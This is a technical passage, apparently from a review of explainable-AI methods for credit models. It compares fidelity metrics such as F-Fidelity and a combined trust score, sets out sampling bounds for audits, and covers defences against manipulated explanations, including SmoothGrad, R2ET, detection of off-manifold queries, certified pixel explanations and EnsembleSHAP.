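Suppose a model outputs the larger of two features, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and both features equal 1. Replacing either feature alone with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. We can compare three explanations: "only feature 1 matters", with scores (1, 0); "both matter equally", with scores (½, ½), which is the SHAP result; and "neither matters", with scores (0, 0).

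| Explanation | Drop when its features go (higher is better) | Drop when only its features stay (lower is better) | Infidelity, deleting one feature at a time | Infidelity, deleting either one or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Both equally | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The explanation "only feature 1" gets the worst possible result when the tester deletes feature 1 and the best possible result when the tester keeps only feature 1. "Neither matters" has a perfect infidelity score if the tester changes one feature at a time, although the two features fully determine the output. If the tester also deletes both features together, SHAP scores best of the three explanations, but scores of (⅓, ⅓) would do better, with an infidelity of 1/9. These results are all correct, but they differ because "feature 1 matters" could mean that the output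 depends on feature 1 or that feature 1 is enough to produce it.

Credit models can have the same structure. If a penalty applies when an applicant has either late payments or high debt, someone with both could clear the late payments and still receive the penalty. An explanation that names late payments is true in that they are enough to trigger the penalty, but it is poor advice about what to change.

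Shanklin and colleagues found that eight common metrics differ in which altered inputs they use, which change in the output counts in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They also built a four-feature model on which infidelity, the keep-only test and the deletion test each ranked a different explanation first. They argue that no metric is correct in general, because a list of scores doesn't specify what is being claimed, and that the choice must depend on what the explanation is for.

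Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to refused applicants, stating the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by each factor's share of the risk score, divided in the style of SHAP. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The division gives 2 to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either factor in the pair would remove the full 4. If the card-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

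If a notice is meant to help people find errors, the bank should test what happens when it corrects each named factor separately. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, the bank should also test correcting both together, since correcting only one would leave the penalty in place.

### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to fix two flaws in the removal tests. The flaw in ROAR is leakage. The explainer's output determines which fields are deleted, so the pattern of missing fields can reveal the label. Suppose an explainer ranks late payments as the most important field for every refused applicant and income for every approved one. After those fields are deleted, a retrained model can classify every applicant by which field is missing. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the explainer a poor score even if the explanations were right.

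The other flaw is that the results depend on explanation size. Nobody knows in advance how many top features should count as the explanation, so the tester has to choose a number, and deleting three features can rank two explainers differently from deleting ten.

F-Fidelity has two stages. The tester first copies the model and trains the copy a little further (fine-tuning) on inputs with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their elements blanked at random. No explainer influences those blanks, so they leak nothing, and one copy serves for every explainer. The tester then takes the top $s$ elements of an explanation, blanks a random selection of them, and measures how much less often the copy $f_r$ classifies correctly:

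$$\text{FFid}^+=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathbf 1\big(f_r(x_i)=y_i\big)-\Pr\big(f_r(\tilde x_i)=y_i\big)\Big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label and $\tilde x_i$ is the input with its random blanks. The number of blanks is about $\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the explanation the tester wants to remove and $d$ is the number of elements in the input. The cap $\beta d$ keeps the test within the range of blanks used to fine-tune the copy. For the 20-feature loan model with $\beta=0.1$, the copy is trained to handle two blank fields. If an explanation has eight features and $\alpha$ is one half, the tester wants to blank four, but the cap reduces this to two. A companion score blanks elements outside the top $s$, which should have little effect if the explanation is good.

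Comparing fidelity metrics requires explainers whose true order of quality is known. Zheng and colleagues took an established explainer and mixed increasing amounts of random noise into its output, usually in six steps from 0% to 100%, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. They compared each metric's ranking with the true order. In the table, 1 means the ranking matches the true order and −1 means it is exactly reversed. "Random deletion" is an earlier method that blanks a random part of the explanation without fine-tuning.

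| Data and explainer | Plain deletion | ROAR | Random deletion | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 images, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet images, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler sensor readings, integrated gradients (blanking low-ranked elements) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
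| Film reviews, integrated gradients | 1.00 | not run | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM, an explainer that highlights image regions, ROAR almost always ranked noise above the real explanation. F-Fidelity was the only method that ranked them mostly correctly. On film reviews every method worked, apparently because language models stay accurate when words are missing. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first blanking inputs at random and checking the model's accuracy. If accuracy stays high, plain deletion is good enough.

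They also prove a theorem about explanation size, $s$. Under idealised assumptions and with a perfect ranking, the score rises until $s$ reaches the number of most influential elements, and eventually falls. A tester can therefore look for the turning point instead of guessing the size.

The F-Fidelity experiments covered images, sensor readings and text, but not tabular data like a bank's. The method also measures the fine-tuned copy, which may not behave exactly like the model that decides the loans. An internal team can check how often the two agree, but an outside verifier usually can't make the copy because fine-tuning requires the model's weights.

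### Do the metrics rank explainers consistently?

Evidence is mixed on whether different metrics rank explainers consistently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the explainer that came first on one metric often came last on another. More recent comparisons find that some groups of metrics agree. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 explainers with 17 metrics on models that process scanned documents. Five fidelity metrics ranked the explainers in much the same order, but all five alter features and measure the change in the output, so their agreement is hardly independent confirmation.

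Two other metrics, infidelity and monotonicity, agreed with none of the rest. Infidelity gave nearly every explainer the same score. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail check that the output moves steadily in one direction as features change, and most explanations failed it because a little noise is enough to break the pattern.

On tabular data, Selbæk and Hammer ranked four explainers for each combination of model and dataset, using their own rebuilding test and several older metrics. The rankings from their test had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with those from infidelity and 0.45 with those from faithfulness correlation, which checks whether the scores of random groups of features track the change in output when those groups are replaced. The correlation with a measure of stability was 0.04, so the more stable explainers were no more likely to be faithful.

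Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations on purpose to see which metrics would detect the damage. When they shuffled SHAP's curves, its $R^2$ in their rebuilding test fell from 0.80 to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the average. Infidelity failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and two measures of simplicity rated damaged explanations better than intact ones. Before relying on a metric, a bank can easily run the same check by scoring its real explanations and shuffled versions of them, then drop the metric if the real ones don't score clearly better.

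A fidelity metric can also favour an explainer that uses a similar calculation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets, using two fidelity metrics. Feature ablation scores a feature by replacing it and recording the change in the output. One of the metrics also replaces features and compares the resulting changes with the explainer's scores, so it nearly repeats feature ablation's own calculation. Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on that metric, far above LIME and SHAP. All three explainers scored nearly the same on the other metric.

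Good fidelity results on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each had a 6% violation rate on a fidelity check for models of California house prices. On a dataset with 11 correlated chemical measurements, the rates were 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME.

These choices let an evaluator steer the test toward a preferred result. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed that seemingly innocent changes to a metric's settings can greatly change the outcome, across several datasets, models and explainers. They propose ranking explainers over many settings instead of one. If a bank will submit its test results to a regulator, the two should also agree on the metric, the replacement values and the pass mark before anyone runs the test.

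### One Trust Score

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose merging stability and fidelity into a single number. For stability, they add small random noise $\delta_i$ to the input $N$ times and measure how far the explanation moves:

$$R(x)=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{JS}\big(\tilde E(x)\,\|\,\tilde E(x+\delta_i)\big).$$

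$\tilde E$ is the list of feature scores rescaled to sum to 1, and $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard distance between two such lists. For fidelity, they replace the top $k$ features with their averages and compute

$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x^{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|},$$

then average over several values of $k$ to get $F(x)$. The Trust Score is $T=wR+(1-w)F$, with $w=0.5$ by default.

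The trial used data about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 253 records and 83 features. Scores ranged from 0.64 for LIME on a boosted-tree model to 0.87 for SHAP on a random forest constrained to reduce overfitting. On a neural network, LIME scored 0.81 and SHAP scored 0.73.

That last result depends on a mistake in the formula. The paper says a fidelity near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing. On the neural network, removing LIME's top three features changed the output by about 2%, and removing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%. SHAP therefore got the lower fidelity score even though it had found features that mattered more. With the sign corrected, SHAP scores higher, at 0.47 to LIME's 0.43.

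Even a corrected formula would not show whether an explainer lacks stability or fidelity. An explainer with a stability of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.3 gets the same 0.6 as one with the figures swapped, although the first gives stable but false explanations and the second gives accurate but unstable ones. The bank that tells everyone "your income was too low" would get at least 0.5 for stability alone.

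In the experiment, SHAP returned zero for every feature on some predictions that the boosted-tree model made with near certainty. The researchers added a tiny constant to make the divergence computable, which turns an all-zero explanation into an even spread over all 83 features. If the explanation is all zeros again after the noise, it counts as perfectly stable. SHAP on this model had the highest stability in the study, 0.98. Its fidelity was 0.62 whether the researchers removed three features or 82, so the fidelity metric could no longer distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

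Ralinirina and colleagues concede that combining stability and fidelity into one number loses nuance, but argue that the weight $w$ at least makes the trade-off explicit. However, a regulator can only judge the trade-off if the bank reports both parts. Listing stability and fidelity on separate lines, with the number of applicants who failed each, would take little more space.

### What a random sample can establish

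Suppose the bank has chosen its test and pass mark, draws 100 applicants at random, and finds that 95 explanations pass. The true pass rate could be somewhat higher or lower. With $\hat p=0.95$, $n=100$ and $z=1.96$, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\approx 0.89\ \text{to}\ 0.98.$$

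Up to about 11% of explanations could therefore be failing, more than double the rate in the sample.

If nothing fails, there is a simpler rule. When the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. A clean run of 100 shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of explanations fail. To get below 1% the bank needs 300 clean trials, and to get below 0.1% it needs 3,000. At the 10 seconds per SHAP explanation that Hwang and colleagues needed, 3,000 explanations take a little over eight hours, which is affordable before a launch.

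These figures hold only if the sample represents the people who will apply. Testing a hundred inputs generated around one applicant shows how faithful the explanation of her decision is, but not how faithful the explainer is across customers. If the bank tries 20 settings and reports the best result, the interval for a single test is not valid.

An overall rate can hide a bad result for a small group. If ten of the 100 applicants are under 25 and all five failures are among them, half of the young applicants in the sample got a bad explanation. With only ten people, the interval for that group runs from about 24% to 76%, so the bank would need a larger sample of young applicants to estimate the group's failure rate more precisely.

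### Average case and worst case

Random sampling estimates how often explanations fail for ordinary applicants, but an adversary looks for the cases where they fail. Suppose the explainer gives a badly wrong explanation for one kind of application that makes up 1 in 10,000. An audit of 300 random applicants will miss it about 97% of the time. The auditor will then correctly report a failure rate below 1%. But a broker who discovers that kind of application can submit as many as he likes, and the failure rate among his clients could be 100%.

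Reporting the largest failure in the sample helps a little. Pereira and colleagues made 20 small random changes to each input and measured the average and largest movement in the explanation. In one group of cases that every model got wrong, SHAP explanations moved by 1.1 on average. The largest movement for each input averaged 3.0 and reached 8.1. Because the test covered only random changes, someone searching deliberately might find a larger movement. Bounding the movement for every input change within a region requires a mathematical guarantee, which some robust explainers provide.

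A dishonest provider is harder to catch than a broker, because the provider can prepare the model for the test. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, propose measuring how much fidelity varies from run to run. They explain the same decision 20 times, each time restoring the features in order of importance and adding up the squared gaps between the restored output and the real one. In their experiments, models built to hide a reliance on race or gender had more variable totals than models that were not.

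With a threshold tuned on a tenth of the cases, this check flagged 97% to 98% of manipulated cases on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and 84% to 100% on German Credit. Checking whether the sensitive feature was among the top three caught 2% to 71%. However, Tang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and a threshold low enough to flag every model would also catch every manipulated one. They also tuned the threshold on the same kind of manipulation they tested it on, so a provider who knows about the check and keeps the variation low might still get past it.

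## What makes an explainer robust, and how much protection does it give?

Designers can make an explainer robust by averaging explanations over many noisy copies of the input, training the model so that its explanations are stable, or making the explainer query the model on more realistic inputs. In tests, these defences often keep more of an explanation's top features in place, though the gains vary a lot between datasets. Some explainers come with a certificate covering every change up to a stated size, but the certified sizes are small so far. Only the sampling and detection methods for LIME and SHAP help much against a dishonest provider.

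### Why gradients change so easily

As the earlier proofs about gradients showed, a ripple too small to notice in the output can still set the slope at a point. Suppose that, near one applicant, the bank's smooth model depends on rescaled income $x_1$ and rescaled savings $x_2$ like this:

$$f = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.08\,x_2 + 0.001\sin(100\,x_1) + \text{a constant}.$$

The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope for income by up to 0.1 in either direction. At $x_1=0$ the slope for income is 0.15, so income ranks above savings. If income rises by 0.03, the score changes by less than 0.002, but the slope for income falls to about −0.05 and savings ranks first.

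The quantity behind this is curvature. For a small change $\delta$ in the input,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each slope changes as each feature changes. The output depends on the gradient and the explanation depends on the Hessian, so an input can have a nearly flat output and a rapidly changing explanation. In the example the second derivative for income reaches 10, although the slope never exceeds 0.15.

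Many neural networks have an extreme version of this problem because they use a function called ReLU, which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Defences that work on curvature don't help a bank that uses decision trees, whose gradients carry almost no information.

### Near in distance, different at the top

Limiting how much an explanation can change requires a way to measure the change. Most early defences used the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists of scores. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, gives an example of what this measure misses, using one original explanation and two altered ones.

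| Feature | Original | Altered, version A | Altered, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Spouse | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Distance from the original | – | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Top three features in common | – | 2 | 3 |

Version A is slightly closer to the original than Version B, but a customer who receives only the top three reasons would see "spouse" instead of "income". Version B keeps the original three reasons. The difference in overlap is larger in the paper's image example, where the closer explanation shares 36% of its top 50 pixels with the original and the farther one shares 92%.

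Chen and colleagues therefore count how many of the top $k$ features survive. They prove that the order of features $i$ and $j$ cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\| \le \frac{I_i(x)-I_j(x)}{\max \|H_i-H_j\|},$$

where $I_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian that describes how this score changes, and the maximum covers nearby inputs. In the income and savings example the gap is 0.07 and the curvature is at most 10, so no change smaller than 0.007 can swap the two. The swap actually happens at about 0.013, so the bound is safe but cautious.

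The formula suggests that a ranking can be made stable by flattening the model or by widening the gap between the features that matter and the rest. Most earlier work tried only flattening. In seven combinations of dataset and training method, Chen and colleagues compared each input's curvature with the time an adversarial search needed to displace its top features. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.42, so curvature alone predicted that time poorly. "Thickness", their name for the average gap between top features and the others across a neighbourhood, had correlations of 0.50 to 0.94. These higher correlations are partly circular, because thickness was measured on inputs that an adversarial search had produced. When they used random noise instead, the correlations fell to between 0.11 and 0.76.

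### Averaging over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad leaves the model alone and averages its gradient over $M$ noisy copies of the input:

$$I_{SG}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla f(x+\beta_m),\qquad \beta_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Rapid ripples mostly cancel out in the average. With noise of $\sigma=0.02$, the ripple in the slope for income shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.014, so the averaged slope stays between 0.036 and 0.064. Savings, with a slope of 0.08, now ranks first whatever the applicant's income.

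Chen and colleagues tested SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies per input on undefended models. They used full access to the model to search for a small change to each input that would displace the top features without changing the decision. SmoothGrad kept more of the top features than the plain gradient on four of the six datasets: 94% against 88% on Adult (census records), 90% against 83% on bank marketing data, 93% against 84% on COMPAS, and 68% against 59% on handwritten digits. It kept fewer on the other two, both sets of brain networks, with 39% against 46% and 60% against 69%.

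Integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one, was just as uneven. It kept 95% of the top features on COMPAS but only 72% on Adult, where the plain gradient did better.

SmoothGrad gives up some fidelity in exchange for robustness. The true slope for income at $x_1=0$ is 0.15, and SmoothGrad gives about 0.064. The lower figure fairly describes the neighbourhood, and it is probably more useful to an applicant planning to earn more, since the ripple wouldn't help her for long. But it isn't the gradient at her application, and a bank that uses it should say that the explanation describes applicants like her. SmoothGrad also needs one gradient calculation for each noisy copy.

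### Training the model for stable explanations

The alternative is to change the model and keep using the exact gradient as the explanation. This doesn't reduce fidelity, because the gradient still accurately describes the new model.

The simplest version replaces ReLU with softplus, $\frac1\rho\ln(1+e^{\rho x})$, which looks almost the same but bends gradually. Its second derivative is never above $\rho/4$, so a smaller $\rho$ gives a smoother model. R2ET, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, adds two terms to the ordinary training error $\mathcal L$:

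$$\min_w\ \mathcal L-\lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}\big(I_i(x)-I_j(x)\big)+\lambda_2\|H(x)\|.$$

The first new term rewards wide gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest, and the second penalises curvature. Each training step needs two extra backward passes through the network to compute gradients. Adversarial training, an older approach, can need 40 because it searches for a damaging input at every step and trains on it.

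The table gives the percentage of the top $k$ features that survived the adversarial search when the explanation was a plain gradient, except on the retinal scans, where it was a list of the most active neurons. Here $k$ is 8 for the first three datasets and 50 for the others.

| Dataset | No defence | Softplus | Curvature penalty only | R2ET, gaps only | Full R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 28 features | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
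| Bank marketing, 18 features | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS, 16 features | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Retinal scans | 71.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| ADHD brain networks | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |

The curvature penalty helped on images and brain networks, but on tabular data it made explanations slightly less stable than no defence, as did full R2ET on the marketing data. Widening the gaps worked much better there. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, had argued that reducing curvature alone cannot secure a ranking.

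The percentages for tabular data also look better than they are. Two lists of 8 features picked at random from 18 would share 44% of their entries on average, so 83% on the marketing data is only about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect overlap.

Chen and colleagues recommend R2ET without the curvature term for datasets with few features, but they base this on the same results it is meant to explain. A bank with a 20-feature neural network could start with softplus, which was never below 95% on the tabular datasets and needs no new training method. If the bank tries R2ET, it should check what the model has learned, because rewarding wide gaps also rewards relying on a few features. The defended models lost little accuracy. Their AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, was at most 0.02 below that of the undefended models. On the marketing data, though, even the undefended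 model's AUC was only 0.64, and guessing would give 0.5.

More recently, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, raise the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network's weights, without adding anything to the training objective. Large steps overshoot narrow valleys in the training error, so training can only settle where the error changes slowly as the weights change. Mehrpanah et al. prove, under idealised assumptions, that a network in such a flat region also tends to have lower curvature with respect to its inputs.

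Sensitivity here is how far an explanation, scaled to length 1, moves under the most disruptive small input change that a search could find. The search penalized changes to the output. The scale runs from 0 to about 2. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a ten-class set of photographs, a higher learning rate cut sensitivity from 0.61 (±0.5) to 0.10 (±0.2). If the output stays the same, the explanation's direction turns by about 6 degrees instead of 36. The spread is wide, so some images will have had much higher or lower sensitivity.

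| Training method, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 77% | Ordinary |
| Higher learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | Ordinary |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 0.11 | 84% | About 4 times as high |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | Higher |
| Softplus from the start | 0.10 | 75% | Ordinary |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 0.00 | 10% | Ordinary |

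The network in the last row had the most stable explanations but was guessing, since 10% is chance with ten classes.

The higher learning rate doesn't reliably stabilise explanations that use attention. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, give each part of the input an attention weight, and some explainers report those weights directly. A function called softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If a layer can put all its weight on one part of an image, a small change to the image may move that weight to another part. This can't happen if the layer has to spread its weight evenly. Training at a high learning rate allows attention to concentrate, which leaves more room for such shifts. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax, the benefit returned, but it depended heavily on the replacement function. Replacing softmax also prevents developers from reusing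 already trained networks. The researchers trained fairly small networks from scratch, so the effect on large pretrained models is unknown.

### Better inputs for LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they query the model with off-manifold inputs, which a provider's model can treat differently from real applications, as the manipulated crime model did. An explainer that uses more realistic queries is harder to fool.

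*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) summarises three robust explainers. Neighbourhood SHAP compares the applicant with similar people instead of the whole population. EMaP chooses its changes so that the artificial inputs keep more of the shape of the real data. CLIME, a version of LIME, applies constraints that an expert writes by hand, such as "nobody has lived at an address for longer than they have been alive", and works only on discrete data. All three reduce the effect of the manipulation. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that it is unclear whether Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the properties that people choose SHAP for, or how good its explanations are when there is no manipulation.

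Their own method works with unmodified LIME or SHAP and looks for answers that don't fit. The auditor collects real records and asks the model to decide each one. For every artificial input, the method then finds the nearest real records and compares their decisions with the decision on the artificial input:

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

$d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the typical distance to those with a different one. Suppose the model approves an artificial application that is at a distance of 4 from its approved neighbours and 1 from its refused neighbours. Its score is 1/(1+4), or 0.2, which is suspiciously low. If the model had refused it, the score would be 0.8.

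The auditor can detect manipulation by comparing the scores of artificial inputs with those of real records. A large gap suggests that the model treats the two differently. The auditor can also use the scores to repair the explanation, by discarding artificial inputs with low scores, drawing new ones until there are enough, and running LIME or SHAP on the resulting set.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested both uses on COMPAS, German Credit and the crime data, with three honest models and five manipulated ones for each explainer. For SHAP, the gap was between −0.05 and 0.00 for honest models and between 0.12 and 0.25 for manipulated ones, so any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the two groups perfectly. For LIME, the ranges were 0.07 to 0.11 and 0.12 to 0.30, so the auditor would have to know to set the threshold between 0.11 and 0.12. Eight cases are too few to show that the same threshold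 would work at another bank.

The repair was more convincing. The manipulated German Credit model decided by gender, so an accurate explanation would rank gender first. The researchers measured the rank correlation between each explanation and the features the model used. For SHAP, the correlation was 0.24 with an unmanipulated model, 0.12 with the manipulated one, and 0.27 after the repair. For LIME, it was 0.27, 0.18 and 0.27. These values look low because even a perfect ranking scores 0.38 when a model uses only one of 20 features.

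The models in these tests were simple rules based on one or two features, and a real credit model would be harder to judge. The auditor also needs realistic records that the provider didn't use for training. These can be expensive to collect, though on COMPAS the method worked almost as well with a tenth of the data. A positive result doesn't prove discrimination because, as Carmichael and Scheirer note, a company might give strange answers to artificial queries to protect privacy or to stop competitors from copying its model.

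### A certificate for each pixel

All the results so far come from searches for attacks, and a better search might find a more damaging one. A certificate rules that out within a stated range. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce a certificate for every pixel of an image, and it works with any explainer that scores pixels.

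They first simplify the explanation by marking the top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". They then make 100 copies of the image, add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and rerun the explainer on every copy. If a pixel gets the same label with probability above a threshold $\tau$, they certify that label, and otherwise they abstain.

To see what the certificate covers, let $p$ be the probability that a pixel counts as important in a noisy copy of image $x$. Suppose an adversary now changes the image by $\delta$. The worst possible explainer marks the pixel important on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and unimportant on the other side. Along that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, and the change moves the centre of the curve $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations towards the boundary. For any explainer, the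 new probability is therefore at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. This stays above one half, so that "important" remains the majority label, if $\|\delta\|<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Since $p$ is above $\tau$ for every certified pixel, all of them are safe within the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)=0.15\times 0.674\approx 0.10,$$

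with the paper's usual settings of $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$. Anani and colleagues state the theorem as if a pixel's result could never change within this radius. The argument supports a slightly weaker claim: a fresh run on the altered image might abstain on the pixel, but its majority label cannot flip.

A radius of 0.10 is small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, the certificate allows an average (root-mean-square) change of 0.10/√150,528, or about 0.00026 per value, which is a fifteenth of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An adversary could change every colour value by one level without anyone noticing, and this would move the image by about 1.5, roughly 15 times the certified radius. The radius would cover a change of one level in about 650 values, or of 25 levels in one value.

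A larger radius needs more noise or a stricter threshold. More noise makes most explanations less consistent, so fewer pixels pass. A stricter threshold needs more samples. At $\tau=0.95$ no pixel passed because 100 copies were too few. A pixel with a true probability of 0.95 gets the same label in all 100 copies with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, which exceeds the 0.1% error the certificate allows. With that error limit, certifying even one pixel at this threshold takes at least 135 copies.

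Anani and colleagues compared 12 explainers on five image networks, using 100 images. They measured how many pixels each explainer could certify. To check whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they joined four images of different classes into a grid, asked for an explanation of one class, and counted the share of certified "important" pixels that fell in the correct quarter. Random placement would give 25%.

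When the explainers scored the input pixels directly, most gradient-based ones had certification rates near zero. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, and LRP, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer, did best. The ranking changed when the explainers scored the network's last spatial layer, where each value covers a patch of the image. There, plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation had the highest certification rates on the convolutional networks, but their localisation was no better than chance. Their explanations were easy to certify because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

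Only the localisation test exposed the problem. A deletion test, the kind of fidelity check described in the previous section, missed it. Deleting the pixels in the grid pattern made the network's confidence collapse, apparently because the deletion itself disrupted the network.

RISE had the best overall balance, but it is slow. It uses 6,000 masks for each explanation, so explaining 100 noisy copies of one image takes 600,000 runs of the network.

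The method could in principle cover a loan application with 20 numerical features. Suppose the bank rescales each feature by its standard deviation, which for income is £15,000. With the same settings, a certificate that income is among the top reasons would hold for any change of up to £1,500 (a tenth of a standard deviation) in income alone. It wouldn't cover one extra late payment unless the standard deviation of late payments were more than 10. Adding noise also makes little sense for categories such as "tenant" or "homeowner".

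Researchers have begun to certify explanations against changes in data as well as in the input. *Certified Circuits*, a 2026 project described by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, does this for methods that pick out the neurons a network uses for a concept. It guarantees that these methods pick the same neurons after a limited number of edits to the example images, and leaves out any neurons it can't guarantee.

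### When the decision changes and the explanation doesn't

The defences above assume an adversary who wants a different explanation for the same decision. They don't stop the loan broker from the first section, who wants to turn a refusal into an approval without the explanation highlighting the altered fields.

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, give what they describe as the first guarantee against this. It applies to a particular kind of model, a random subspace ensemble. The ensemble shows a base model many random groups of $k$ features, with all the others blanked out, and takes a majority vote. The score of feature $i$ for the decision $\hat y$ is

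$$\alpha_i=\frac1d\,\Pr\big(\text{the group votes for }\hat y \mid \text{the group contains feature } i\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The scores add up to the share of the vote that $\hat y$ received. Wang and Jia prove that they also rank features in the same order as Shapley values for the ensemble, if groups of fewer than $k$ features count as random guesses.

The guarantee works because the broker can only change the votes of groups that contain an altered field. Take the 20-feature loan model with groups of four, and suppose that, for every feature, 45% of the groups containing it vote to approve. The broker alters income, which appears in 20% of all groups. To win the vote, he has to convert 5% of all groups, all of them containing income, so the approval rate among groups with income rises from 45% to at least 70%. Income would still come first in the explanation of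 the approval even if he mainly converted groups that also contain another field, such as age. Only 3.2% of groups contain both income and age, and converting all of those that had voted to refuse would raise the rate for age to just 54%.

Real features start with unequal votes, so a field that already favoured approval could still rank above the altered one. The theorem uses the actual votes to calculate the minimum number of altered features that must appear among the top $e$, however the adversary alters up to $T$ features. This minimum rises when the explanation lists more features and falls when the adversary can alter more.

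Wang and Jia tested EnsembleSHAP on text, where each word is a feature. They used IMDb film reviews with planted trigger words that made the ensemble give the wrong answer. EnsembleSHAP's top five words included 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values. After a word-swapping attack, deleting the top-ranked 10% of words changed the ensemble's answer for 98% of reviews, compared with 84.5% for Shapley values and 28% for LIME. The comparison gives EnsembleSHAP an advantage because the other two methods explained the base model, not the ensemble. Running them on the ensemble could take a million queries per input, which makes it impractical.

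If a bank already runs such an ensemble, the explanation adds about 0.03 seconds, because it reuses the ensemble's votes. But the ensemble needs 1,000 predictions for each decision in the default setting and 10,000 for the certificates, and a model that uses only four of 20 features at a time may well be less accurate. The guarantee also doesn't apply to an ordinary model.

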